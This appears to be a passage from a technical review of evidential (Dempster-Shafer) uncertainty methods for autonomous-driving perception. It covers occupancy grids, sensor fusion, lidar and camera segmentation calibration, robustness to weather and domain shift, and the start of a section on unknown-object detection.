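Most robot mapping software still uses Bayes' rule with one probability per cell. To compare it with Dempster's rule, researchers convert the three masses to a probability by splitting the unknown mass evenly between "occupied" and "free". The worked cell's probability of being occupied is then 0.51 + 0.34/2 = 0.68. The same conversion gives 0.80 for the lidar reading alone and 0.35 for the radar reading, which Bayes' rule also combines into 0.68. The methods differ when readings agree. Two independent lidar readings that each assign a mass of 0.6 to "occupied" give a probability of 0.92 under Dempster's rule and 0.94 under Bayes' rule, so confidence grows a little more slowly under Dempster's rule.

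Earlier studies often reported an advantage for evidential maps over Bayesian ones. In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) argue that some of this advantage may come from the sensor settings. Researchers had chosen these separately for each method, so a single reading could change one map more than the other. In their own multi-robot experiment, the choice of settings alone turned a 12% advantage for the evidential map in the sharpness of object boundaries into a 22% advantage for the Bayesian map.

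Berlenko and Krinkin then matched the settings so that a single reading gave the same probability under Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule. On each measure, Bayes' rule did better in all 15 simulated comparisons, but the differences were between 0.001 and 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1. With a different matching criterion, Dempster's rule gave sharper boundaries and better Brier scores. A path planner performed practically the same on both kinds of map. The tests used simulations and two indoor lidar datasets, which lack the traffic and weather of a road, and only the probabilities were scored. These results make it hard to justify an evidential map by the accuracy of its occupancy estimates. The remaining justification is its separate value for "unknown", if that value can be trusted.

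### Learning to read the sensor

The software also needs an inverse sensor model, a rule for turning raw readings into masses. A geometric model follows each lidar beam, adds some mass for "free" to the cells the beam crosses, and adds mass for "occupied" to the cell where it reflects. This model cannot infer that a car continues behind its visible bumper, and radar returns are often too sparse and noisy for it to work well.

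Wirges, Stiller and Hartenbach (2018), in *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning*, trained networks to predict a dense occupancy map from a single lidar scan, filling the gaps that one scan leaves. For each of 7,707 scans of car parks, cities, rural roads and highways, they built the dense map from all scans within two seconds before and after it. Each reflection contributed 0.4 to "occupied", each passing beam contributed 0.1 to "free", and Yager's rule combined these values.

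Moving objects blur such a map, but Yager's rule reduces this effect. If a car crosses a cell and the sensor records three reflections there and ten beams passing through, the formula gives occupied 0.27, free 0.14 and unknown 0.59. The training target then marks the cell as mostly unknown instead of as a permanent obstacle.

Wirges and colleagues also measured the most dangerous mistake, predicting free space where the target map strongly indicates an obstacle. Changing the loss to penalise overestimates of free space cut this error from 44.8 to 3.4 (in their units) for the same network design. But the average error rose by about 30%, and the predicted unknown mass rose to 1.13 times that of the target. The amount of unknown space on a learned map therefore depends partly on how cautious its designers want it to be.

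Bauer and colleagues did the same for radar. They trained an evidential network on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, to predict from radar what a lidar-based geometric model would show. When they added every prediction to the map with Dempster's rule, they double-counted evidence, and small errors in hidden areas accumulated into false obstacles.

The method compares the unknown mass of each new prediction with that of the map and discounts the prediction according to the difference. A prediction with an unknown mass of 0.45 keeps roughly 46% of its weight if the map's unknown mass is 0.50, and none if it is 0.40. The network alone cannot lower a cell's unknown mass below a set floor, but the geometric model can, which lets a planner distinguish the network's predictions from measurements.

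The table gives the overlap (IoU, in percent) between each radar map and the lidar reference.

| Source of the radar map | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, every prediction added in full | 61.8 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Network, only new information added | 71.6 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| Geometric model | 76.7 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| Geometric model and discounted network | 76.9 | 5.4 | 45.7 |

Discounting quadrupled the overlap for unknown cells, which shows how much harm the repeated guesses had done. But the geometric model alone scored higher than the network on all three classes, and adding the network to it barely improved free space. The scoring probably explains part of the gap on unknown cells, because the reference counts any cell the lidar did not see as unknown, even when the network guesses its state correctly. Bauer and colleagues claim the benefit is a map that fills in sooner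 and further ahead. Overlap for occupied cells was 6% or less in every case, so none of these radar maps located obstacles precisely.

### Free space is not always road

Even a perfect occupancy map would not show where a car may drive. Capellier and colleagues point out that pavements and fields are unoccupied too. A lidar can also miss a hole or a drop, and a geometric model that marks every cell under a beam as free assumes there are none.

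Capellier and colleagues trained three networks to label each lidar point as road or not road, using labels generated automatically from a detailed map. One network received the points' Cartesian coordinates, another their spherical coordinates, and the third their reflected intensity and the beam's elevation. The inputs differed to make the networks more independent, as Dempster's rule requires. On scans labelled by hand, the combined networks reached an IoU of 0.82 and an F1 score (which penalises both missed road and false road) of 0.90. Used alone, the three designs averaged F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.87.

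This gain does not show an advantage for evidence theory because, as Capellier and colleagues note, their combined classification is mathematically the same as treating the three networks' probabilities as independent and multiplying them. They also used a version of entropy designed for belief functions to check whether the masses were uncertain on misclassified points. This measure can detect conflict, but it cannot show whether the unknown mass rose where the networks were wrong, because their formula gives a point with all its mass on "unknown" an entropy of zero.

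In *Mapping LiDAR and Camera Measurements in a Dual Top-View Grid Representation* (2022), Richter, Bieder and colleagues store two sets of masses for each cell. The first describes the ground (street, sidewalk or other), and the second describes what stands on it, such as a car or a pedestrian. A cell can therefore have high mass for both "street" and "car", which would count as a contradiction in a single set of mutually exclusive labels.

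### From simulation to the road

A learned sensor model needs correct maps to train on, and labeling every cell around a car by hand is difficult. In *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021), van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues generated these maps in a driving simulator. A simulated lidar with 32 layers supplied the input, and a second with 3,000 layers supplied a nearly complete map as the correct answer. They trained an evidential network on 10,000 such pairs from one simulated urban area, using Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss and KL penalty.

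The first test used 100 samples from another part of the same simulated city. Throughout the test drive, the network's output was closer to the correct map than a geometric model's, and it left fewer cells unknown. For example, the network had learned to mark the whole area under a vehicle as occupied when only one side was visible.

Van Kempen and colleagues then ran the network on lidar scans from one of their research vehicles, similar in shape and sensor setup to the simulated one. They call the results promising but write that performance "cannot keep up" with the simulation. They give two example scenes and no measurements, so the study does not show how much accuracy was lost in the change from simulated to real scans. It also does not show whether the unknown mass rose where the network was wrong, the property that would make the map safe to use after such a change.

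The training procedure gives some reason to doubt that the network will lower its evidence when a scan looks unfamiliar, for instance because rain has scattered the beams. For a cell that the simulated lidar could not observe, the correct output is zero for both "occupied" and "free", so the KL penalty applies to all of the evidence for that cell. Unlike the standard classifiers of the previous section, this network therefore sees examples where it should output almost no evidence. But those examples train it only to recognise cells hidden behind objects in a simulated city.

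### Three-dimensional occupancy

Recent systems predict three-dimensional occupancy from cameras alone, dividing space into small cubes called voxels. Lidar still supplies the training labels, and evidence theory is now also used to improve them. In *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving*, Kälble, Wirges and colleagues (2024) count the lidar reflections and passing beams in each voxel over up to 50 scans, correct for the motion of vehicles, and convert the counts into masses for occupied, free and unknown.

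They tested the labels by tracing each lidar beam through the finished map to the first occupied voxel and comparing that distance with the measured one. On nuScenes, the average error fell from 1.80 metres with Occ3D, a widely used set of labels, to 1.25 metres with their labels at the same voxel size. On the Waymo driving data it fell from 3.23 to 1.51 metres, although they had tuned their settings only on a small part of nuScenes. This is modest evidence that the counting method also works with another lidar.

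A camera network trained on the new labels had an error of 1.42 metres on nuScenes, against 1.89 for the same network trained on the old ones. Part of the improvement came from the way Kälble and colleagues used the unknown mass to give poorly observed voxels less weight in the loss. Without this weighting, the error was 1.55 metres. Training the network to predict "unknown" as a third output helped much less, lowering the error from 1.44 to 1.42 metres. That output came from an ordinary softmax, so the trained model is not an evidential network in the sense used here, even though its labels come from evidence theory.

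Kälble and colleagues also checked whether the unknown mass indicates where the map is wrong. For each beam, they calculated the shortest and longest distances that the masses allowed, by counting all unknown mass first as occupied and then as free. A wider range means more uncertainty. In their plots, beams with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, both for the labels and for the camera network's predictions, though the ranges tended to overstate the uncertainty slightly. They report no summary figure such as an AUROC, and they tested the camera network on scenes from the same collection as its training data. The results support using unknown mass as a warning on familiar roads, but they don't show whether it would work in new cities or with new sensors.

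*EvOcc*, the follow-up by Kälble, Wirges and colleagues (2025), adds object classes to the voxels. The new labels improved mean IoU, measured along lidar beams, by at least 15.8% over earlier label sets, and a camera model trained with them improved by 5.5%. These are gains in accuracy, and the evidence behind them describes the training data rather than the images a car's camera would capture in use.

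Other groups measure uncertainty in the prediction itself. Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Generating Evidential BEV Maps in Continuous Driving Space*, replace the grid with overlapping Gaussian distributions, from which a vehicle can obtain Dirichlet evidence for any point on the ground. Without using evidence theory, *Α-OCC* passes uncertainty about depth through the camera network and then applies conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. That guarantee is more explicit than any provided by an unknown mass, but it also depends on held-out data that resemble the driving conditions the vehicle will meet.

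### Combining cameras and lidar when one fails

Dempster's rule works for object classes as well as for occupancy, and it may offer a simple way to combine detections. Suppose a camera network and a lidar network both classify an object as a car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. At night, the camera network outputs one unit of evidence for "car", which gives it an uncertainty mass of 0.75. The lidar network outputs nine units for "pedestrian", which gives it an uncertainty mass of 0.25. The rule assigns 0.69 to pedestrian, 0.08 to car and 0.23 to unknown, so the result favors the better sensor without any special logic for darkness.

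This works only if the camera network's evidence decreases in the dark. If the network still outputs nine units for "car", the result is 0.43 for each class and 0.14 for unknown. The previous section explained why evidence can stay high on unfamiliar images, and a sensor failure often produces such images.

*Intelligent vehicles semantic segmentation using evidential deep learning* describes a network that combines lidar and camera features first and then applies evidence theory in its decision stage. Its uncertainty estimate applies to the combined result, so it cannot be used to identify which sensor caused a problem. Producing separate evidence for each sensor requires a separate network for each.

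In *A Conflict-Guided Evidential Multimodal Fusion for Semantic Segmentation*, Deregnaucourt, Laghmara and colleagues use a separate network for each sensor and do not rely on each network to detect its own failure. Each network labels every pixel and can assign mass to the set of all classes, which represents "unknown". For each pixel, the method calculates a sensor's conflict c, the average distance between its masses and those of the other sensors, and converts it into a reliability of √(1 − c²). It then discounts each sensor's masses according to its reliability and combines them with Dempster's rule. A sensor keeps 87% of its weight at a conflict of 0.5 and 44% at 0.9.

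They tested this on DeLiVER, a synthetic driving dataset with colour, depth, lidar and event camera images (an event camera records changes in brightness). After training with all four sensors, they replaced a sensor's image with a blank one. They compared the method with CMNeXt, a leading network that mixes the sensors' features in its middle layers. The table shows mean IoU in percent.

| Working sensors | CMNeXt | Evidential, no discounting | Evidential, with discounting |
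|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 53.0 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| All except depth | 20.5 | 12.7 | 31.7 |
| All except colour | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.9 |

Discounting greatly improved the score when the depth image failed and lowered it slightly otherwise. When Deregnaucourt and colleagues used an older network design without discounting, the score was 1.1% for every sensor combination that lacked depth, even with the other three sensors working. The network given the blank depth image probably kept assigning high mass to one class and overrode the others. It could have put that mass on "unknown" but apparently did not, so the protection had to come from comparing its output with those of the other sensors.

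Deregnaucourt and colleagues report the overlap scores but not the reliabilities, so readers can only infer whether the weight moved off the failed sensor. Because they trained separate models with and without discounting, some of the recovery may come from better training of the colour network rather than from discounting at the moment of failure.

A blank image is also a simpler failure than most bad weather. DeLiVER includes adverse weather and faults such as motion blur and overexposure, but the comparison pools the results, so it does not show how well the method works in fog or at night. *SAMFusion* (2025), a study of fusion without evidence theory, notes that researchers typically validate fusion systems only on data from favourable weather. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that an ordinary camera–lidar detector performed significantly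 worse without lidar. *RAF* (2026) addresses a harder case for camera, lidar and radar fusion, in which weather obscures only parts of the camera image. It estimates reliability without Dempster's rule, which makes it a direct rival to evidential methods.

Comparing evidential methods with one another also matters, because the combination rule affects how errors from an unreliable source spread. Ben Ayed, Dachraoui and colleagues (2025) review this question for vehicles that share what they perceive, and test different combination rules on scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. Discounting matters more when vehicles share a map, because the unreliable source may be another car.

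Conflict-based discounting cannot identify the faulty sensor when there are only two, because the conflict is the same for both and the method discounts them equally. With more sensors, it favors the majority, which can be wrong. Deregnaucourt and colleagues found an example on MCubeS, a small set of real outdoor images used for labeling materials. The near-infrared camera was the only sensor that could detect human bodies on its own, with an IoU of 14.3%. Adding one other sensor raised this to between 16% and 21%. With all four sensors it fell to 4.8%, because the other three agreed on the wrong class.

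## Segmenting road scenes under changes of place and weather

An occupancy map shows which cells are occupied, but driving also requires knowing whether an object is a pedestrian, a parked car or a hedge. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every camera pixel or lidar point. An evidential segmentation network outputs K evidence values for each pixel, and the formulas for S, p_k and u apply to each pixel separately. Neighbouring pixels can have quite different uncertainty, for example high along the edge of a cyclist and low on the road below.

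Many lidar networks first unroll the scan into a range view, a panoramic image with one row per laser channel and one column per direction. Each pixel stores the distance to the reflecting surface, its position and the strength of the reflection. A range view of 64 rows and 1,024 columns yields 65,536 Dirichlet distributions, one per pixel. Other networks sort the points into a grid seen from above or into three-dimensional cells.

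### Why rare classes suffer

Training averages the loss over all labelled pixels, and a pedestrian covers few of them. If one pixel in 1,000 belongs to a person and a network confidently mislabels all of these pixels, the average loss rises by only 0.002, because the squared error of a confident mistake is capped at about 2. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the network gives "person" a probability of 0.0001, the loss on a missed pixel is 9.2, and it keeps rising as the probability falls. The KL penalty further disadvantages rare classes because it also applies to any evidence for "person" on the other 999 pixels, including those showing poles and tree trunks that look like people from a distance.

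Expected calibration error (ECE) can hide failures on rare classes because it gives every point the same weight. Being certain and wrong about every pedestrian would raise it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Mean IoU reveals these failures because it weights every class equally. *On the Calibration of Uncertainty Estimation in LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation* (2023) examines how several uncertainty methods behave on such under-represented classes.

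### EvLPSNet, an early evidential lidar network

Sirohi, Marvi and colleagues introduced EvLPSNet in *Uncertainty-aware LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation* (2022). It labels every lidar point and separates individual objects, such as two cars parked side by side. They had already built a camera version in *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation* (2022).

EvLPSNet sorts the points of a scan into 480 × 360 × 32 cells around the vehicle, about 5.5 million, most of them empty. Sirohi and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving when they trained on all cells, and that the uncertainty was poorly calibrated when they trained only on occupied ones. They therefore trained on all cells until accuracy levelled off and then on occupied cells for some further epochs, which improved both accuracy and calibration.

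Sirohi and colleagues compared EvLPSNet with Panoptic-PolarNet, the softmax network on which it builds, using the public SemanticKITTI driving data. With 1 − u as the confidence, EvLPSNet had a calibration error of 7.1%, against 13.2% for the softmax network and 10.5% for the same network with temperature scaling. The team fitted the temperature on the same validation set they used for the test scores, so the comparison, if anything, favoured temperature scaling. However, temperature scaling cut the error of another softmax network, EfficientLPS, from 16.5% to 7.7%, close to EvLPSNet's result.

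EvLPSNet also uses its uncertainty to correct labels. A small network relabels the 20,000 most uncertain points, and any point with a probability below 0.4 takes the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. These two steps raised mean IoU from 63.5% to 64.0% and helped most with small objects, but they made the model's confidence less reliable, raising the calibration error from 2.7% to 7.1%.

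Sirohi and colleagues trained and tested EvLPSNet only on SemanticKITTI, so their study does not show how the network would perform in another city or with another scanner.

### Five training objectives compared

Turacan and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained two range-view networks, SalsaNext and a newer design by Reichert and colleagues, on three datasets: SemanticKITTI (suburban), SemanticTHAB (urban) and Panoptic-CUDAL (rural Australian roads in rain). For each of the six combinations, they used five training objectives:

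- the softmax baseline, trained with cross-entropy and Lovász-Softmax, a loss term that targets IoU directly
- the standard evidential loss, with squared error and a KL penalty
- EvLPSNet's loss, which takes the negative logarithm of the true class's probability p_k and adds a KL penalty
- cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, without a penalty
- their own method, Invascal

The table shows SalsaNext's results on SemanticKITTI, in percent. The entropy-based error is a version of ECE that uses one minus the normalised entropy as the confidence.

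| Objective | Mean IoU | Person IoU | Bicycle IoU | ECE | Entropy-based error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.7 | 63.7 | 32.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Standard evidential loss | 46.5 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| EvLPSNet's loss | 50.6 | 36.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Averaged cross-entropy | 47.3 | 39.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Invascal | 59.0 | 63.5 | 41.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

The network trained with the standard loss had the lowest ECE but missed nearly every pedestrian, so a developer who chose a network by ECE alone would pick it.

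The size of the collapse depends on the network and the data. With the newer network on SemanticTHAB, the standard loss gave a person IoU of 70.5%, compared with 71.4% for softmax. With the same network on SemanticKITTI, EvLPSNet's loss raised mean IoU from 52.9% to 55.5%. Averaged over all six combinations, mean IoU was 53.4% for softmax, 52.1% for EvLPSNet's loss, 51.5% for averaged cross-entropy and 49.0% for the standard loss.

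Some of the difference may come from the Lovász term. The softmax baseline and Invascal include it, but the three evidential losses, as Turacan and colleagues describe them, do not. Sirohi and colleagues added an evidential version of the term for the last five epochs of EvLPSNet's training and found that this improved performance significantly. The comparison shows that the standard loss can fail badly on rare classes, but it may therefore overstate how much evidential training has to reduce accuracy.

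The KL penalty explains much of the low ECE. For the newer network on SemanticKITTI, adding the penalty to the squared-error loss cut ECE from 3.8% to 1.3%. Adding it to the other two evidential losses also lowered ECE, but by less.

Turacan and colleagues argue that the entropy-based error is the better guide because it reflects all the class probabilities, not just the highest one. On SemanticKITTI, the standard loss ranks last on this measure for both networks. But the measure can show a large error even when the top probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a network with 19 classes gives its first choice a probability of 0.8, divides the rest evenly among the other 18, and is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its normalised entropy is 0.37, so the entropy-based confidence is 0.63 and the error is 17 percentage points. Evidential networks tend to produce this pattern because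 they share the uncertainty mass equally among all classes.

Neither measure shows whether misclassified points are more uncertain than correct ones. Turacan and colleagues did not report an error-detection AUROC or a risk-coverage curve, so their results do not show how well the uncertainty would warn of errors.

### A separate output for strength

In a standard evidential network, the same K numbers determine both the preferred class and the total evidence. Invascal determines the two separately.

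The first output, the preference, is an ordinary softmax distribution π over the classes. Turacan and colleagues train it with the same loss as the softmax baseline, which is why accuracy barely changes. The second output is a single non-negative number per pixel, the strength s. (Elsewhere in this report, strength means S, which here equals K + s.) The network calculates s from its last layer of features, optionally together with the highest preference probability and its lead over the second highest. The two outputs then combine:

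- e_k = s · π_k, so the total evidence is s
- p_k = (1 + s · π_k) / (K + s)
- u = K / (K + s)

Changing s makes the probabilities flatter or sharper but never changes their order. Turacan and colleagues give an example with three classes and preferences of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). With s = 1, the probabilities are about (0.48, 0.27, 0.25) and u is 0.75, so uncertainty is high even though the network strongly prefers the first class. With s = 30, the probabilities are about (0.85, 0.11, 0.04) and u is 0.09.

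Turacan and colleagues train s with a loss that pushes 1 − u towards the probability that the preference output gives to the true class. In the example, this target is 0.90 if the first class is correct, which corresponds to s = 27, and 0.09 if the second class is correct, which corresponds to s = 0.3. Capping the target at 0.99 gives the loss a finite optimum, whereas the standard loss lets evidence for the true class grow without limit. The strength loss does not adjust the preference output, so it can't trade accuracy for better calibration.

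This design makes Invascal's u closer to a forecast of the preference output's accuracy than to a measure of missing evidence. If a point is equally likely to be a pole or a tree trunk, the preferences might be (0.5, 0.5, 0). The target for 1 − u is then 0.5 whichever class is correct, so u is about 0.5. A standard evidential network could give the same point a u of 0.03 if it had plenty of evidence for both classes. Invascal's u may work well for warning about mistakes, but it is less useful for separating ambiguous points from unfamiliar ones.

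The method also assumes that softmax probabilities are too high. If the preferences (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) were already correct, the average target would be 0.90² + 0.09² + 0.01² = 0.82, and the combined probability for the first class would be about 0.80, which is too low. Softmax was overconfident on the datasets in the study, and Invascal had a lower ECE than the softmax baseline in all six combinations. EvLPSNet's loss had an even lower ECE in each.

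### The comparison on rainy roads

Turacan and colleagues also compared Invascal with other ways to correct the softmax version of SalsaNext, some needing less compute and some needing more. They used the rainy Panoptic-CUDAL data, fitted a temperature on a quarter of the validation scans and tested every method on the rest. The error figures are percentages.

| Method | ECE | Entropy-based error | ECE for people | Frames per second |
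|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.8 | 4.9 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 3.7 | 3.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 3.9 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| Invascal | 2.8 | 1.7 | 54.2 | 64.9 |

Invascal had the lowest error on both overall measures at nearly the speed of softmax, and it needs no held-out scans to fit a temperature. The overall improvement came mainly from large classes such as road, buildings and vegetation. For people, the class that would matter most to a driver in the rain, the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 50 percentage points with every method.

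Turacan and colleagues' Panoptic-CUDAL results probably contain a copying mistake. For four of the five objectives, they report exactly the same ECE and entropy-based error for both networks, although the networks' accuracy differs. The newer network's figures are more likely to be wrong, because their separate comparison supports the SalsaNext softmax figures.

Turacan and colleagues did not test their networks under a shift, although they describe the three datasets as allowing evaluation "under domain and condition shifts". They tested each of their 30 networks only on scans from the dataset it was trained on, so the network they tested in the rain had already seen rain in training.

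### How much a new city or scanner matters for lidar

Tests of ordinary softmax networks show how severe such a change can be. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on SemanticKITTI or nuScenes and tested them, without adaptation, on ParisLuco3D, a set of scans from Paris that includes rainy drives. nuScenes and ParisLuco3D use the same 32-channel scanner, while SemanticKITTI uses one with 64 channels. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

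| Network | Input format | SemanticKITTI | SemanticKITTI to Paris | nuScenes | nuScenes to Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 3D cells | 64.3 | 33.3 | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| SPVCNN | 3D cells and points | 65.3 | 31.5 | 72.6 | 32.1 |
| CENet | range view | 62.6 | 2.9 | 73.3 | 31.6 |
| FRNet | range view | 66.0 | 3.4 | 75.1 | 28.5 |

A new city and new weather cut accuracy by more than half, even with the same scanner. When the scanner also changed, the two range-view networks failed almost completely, and both had an IoU of 0.0% for people.

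This matters for evidential methods because both networks that Turacan and colleagues used take range views as input. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested one of them, SalsaNext, on scans with simulated damage, and its mean IoU on SemanticKITTI fell from 55.9% to 34.9% in fog and to 45.6% in snow. They also ran it on an embedded computer suited to vehicles, where it processed 9.2 scans per second. The scanner produces ten per second, so there is no time for repeated passes.

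*Towards Generalized Range-View LiDAR Segmentation in Adverse Weather* (2025) attributes part of the weakness to two effects of weather. Reflections from raindrops, snow or fog can hide valid neighbouring points in the panoramic image and distort the shapes of objects. Weather also changes the strength of reflections, and the dense image format amplifies these fluctuations.

*Calib3D* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assessed 28 networks on ten three-dimensional datasets, including some with adverse weather, and found that accuracy drops for points far from the vehicle while softmax confidence does not drop to match. It corrects this with a temperature that rises with distance, which lowers the confidence of distant points more than that of near ones. An evidential network would need its evidence to fall in the same way. A single temperature for all points can't make this distance-dependent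 correction, and neither can a single threshold on u if the evidence for distant points stays too high.

On the Paris scans, a useful warning would mark misclassified points as uncertain but not correctly classified ones. Neither Turacan and colleagues nor Sirohi and colleagues tested for this.

### Camera networks in other places and weather

Camera-based studies usually start from Cityscapes, a set of street images taken mostly in German cities by day and in good weather. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested networks trained on Cityscapes with images from India (the IDD dataset) and with images of fog, rain, snow and night (ACDC). From Cityscapes to ACDC, segmentation error roughly doubled for recent networks and tripled for older ones. Calibration error rose about 40-fold for all of them, so the recent networks' gains in accuracy did not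 come with similar gains in the reliability of their stated confidence.

Temperature scaling fitted on Cityscapes barely reduced calibration error on the Indian or bad-weather images. A method that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel did better, especially under strong shifts, and improved detection of misclassified pixels.

De Jorge and colleagues also tested whether average confidence could be used to distinguish Cityscapes images from shifted ones. A small, relatively inaccurate network did this best, so a high score on this test does not show that a network is reliable.

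*ACDC* (2021), which introduced the bad-weather images, reports that networks trained in normal conditions perform much worse in bad weather, and that labelled bad-weather images are indispensable for high accuracy. Pre-training on very large image collections helps to some extent. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) identified it as one of the main factors in how well nearly 100 entries did in a competition on reliability under realistic disturbances.

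### Evidential warnings under shift

The doctoral thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) addressed evidential warnings under shift before most of these driving tests. It proposed KLoS, a score for evidential networks that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the network's Dirichlet distribution is from the sharply peaked one expected for a clear example of the predicted class. A nearly flat distribution with parameters such as (1.3, 1.2, 1.1) is far from that peak because there is little evidence, and one with parameters such as (50, 50, 1) is far from it because the evidence is split between two classes. KLoS can therefore flag both missing and conflicting evidence with a single number, which neither u nor entropy can do alone.

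Corbière also trained a second network to estimate the score, which improved results further on several image-classification datasets. The thesis's tests under shift used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain tiny everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Its road-scene experiments test another method, which trains a second network to predict the probability that a softmax network gives to the true class. Turacan and colleagues later used that probability as the target for their strength output.

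KLoS still depends on the evidence the network produces. If a foggy image yields high evidence for a single wrong class, the distribution is close to the expected peak and the score does not flag the error.

Other single-pass methods have had similar trouble. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) examined methods that estimate uncertainty from a network's internal features, for instance from their distance to the features of training images. These methods recognised unfamiliar inputs well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide to accuracy when conditions changed gradually, both on corrupted Cityscapes images and in the CARLA driving simulator. One cause of failure in such methods is feature collapse, in which the network discards details it does not need for its training task. If fog and clear air then produce the same features,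 no score calculated from those features can distinguish them. Evidence is also calculated from these features, so it has the same weakness.

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) started from SAM2, a segmentation model pre-trained on a very large image collection, and trained versions of it on Cityscapes road scenes with different uncertainty methods, including an evidential one. They then tested these versions on Cityscapes images with synthetic rain and fog at the most severe settings.

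One measure was the share of wrong pixels whose uncertainty was above the median for their image. Half of all pixels lie above the median, so a random score would give about 50%. The table compares the softmax baseline, an ensemble of ten decoders that share one encoder, and the evidential version. All figures are percentages.

| Test images | Method | Mean IoU | ECE | Wrong pixels above median uncertainty |
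|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Softmax | 76.6 | 1.0 | 76.2 |
| Clear | Ensemble of decoders | 74.4 | 0.7 | 91.7 |
| Clear | Evidential | 70.8 | 5.0 | 51.1 |
| Rain | Softmax | 46.7 | 5.1 | 80.9 |
| Rain | Ensemble of decoders | 45.7 | 7.1 | 83.2 |
| Rain | Evidential | 40.9 | 12.2 | 75.1 |
| Fog | Softmax | 54.0 | 3.1 | 80.1 |
| Fog | Ensemble of decoders | 51.1 | 4.8 | 89.5 |
| Fog | Evidential | 51.0 | 14.3 | 67.1 |

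The evidential version was the worst on every measure in clear weather, rain and fog. It also did worse than the two other methods, Monte Carlo dropout and averaging over altered copies of the image. In clear weather, its uncertainty was hardly better than chance at identifying misclassified pixels. It improved in rain and fog but still trailed softmax. Its remaining advantage was that it took 73 milliseconds per image, against 315 for the ensemble and 656 for dropout, though softmax took only 59.

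These results may not apply to all evidential networks. Landgraf and colleagues used the standard squared-error loss with a KL penalty, a loss that also gave the lowest accuracy in the lidar comparison. They calculated uncertainty from entropy, so they did not test u itself. The rain and fog were synthetic, and real weather may affect the methods differently.

The network design of Landgraf and colleagues may also have contributed. Accuracy fell drastically when a single output supplied both the class and the evidence, so they used a separate output for each. Invascal also has two outputs, but its strength output learns from the probability that the other output gives to the true class. The standard loss in Landgraf and colleagues' network does not link the two outputs this way, so the evidence can be high where the predicted class is wrong. No one has tested whether Invascal would do better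 in rain or fog on a network trained in clear weather.

### Alternatives that have worked under shift

Simple changes to ordinary training are an alternative to evidential networks. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained a softmax network on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD, a driving dataset that includes rain, snow and night. ECE rose from 1.5% on Cityscapes to 9.6% on BDD. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and colours of the training images reduced ECE on BDD to 5.1% and raised mean IoU from 42.8% to 49.1%, without adding computation in the vehicle.

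An ensemble of five networks with different backbones and training images had an ECE of 1.1% on BDD, compared with an average of 4.6% for its members. Its ECE was about the same when Cygert and colleagues trained on images from a computer game and tested on Cityscapes. The ensemble is the stronger benchmark for reliability under shift, but it needs five passes per image.

A network can also be trained on unlabelled images from the new place. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) alters each unlabelled image in two ways and compares the network's labels for the same pixel. If the labels agree, they are probably correct. If they differ, the network learns to treat similar pixels as uncertain. Once trained, the network needs only one pass per image and marks a pixel as uncertain when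 its features are too far from those typical of every known class.

They tested this on three driving domains that range from dense city streets to off-road tracks. In the hardest domain, the method beat the uncertainty and out-of-distribution methods they compared it with by up to 10.7% in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. However, someone must drive through the new domain and retrain the network before its warnings can be trusted there.

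## Detecting unknown objects on the road

A mattress or a deer in the lane belongs to none of the network's classes, whereas rain or a new city changes how familiar objects look. An evidential network should assign a high uncertainty mass u to such an unknown object, so that the vehicle can slow down or steer around it without knowing what it is.

The standard training loss does not ensure low evidence on unknown objects, so researchers have looked for other ways to lower it. An early example, *Identifying Out of Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks* (Hammam, 2023), reported better results than a network trained with cross-entropy. Later designs change the loss, measure how familiar an image's features are, or train the network on objects that stand in for unknown ones. The last approach, called outlier exposure, has made the largest difference in most camera tests.

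### The usual tests

Most camera studies train a network on the 19 classes of Cityscapes and test it on images that contain something else. The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark uses three collections:

- LostAndFound has 1,203 images of streets on which researchers placed small obstacles such as boxes, stones and tyres.
- RoadObstacle21 has 412 images with a wider range of obstacles and conditions, including debris and furniture.
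- RoadAnomaly21 has 100 selected images of unusual things, such as animals and rare vehicles.

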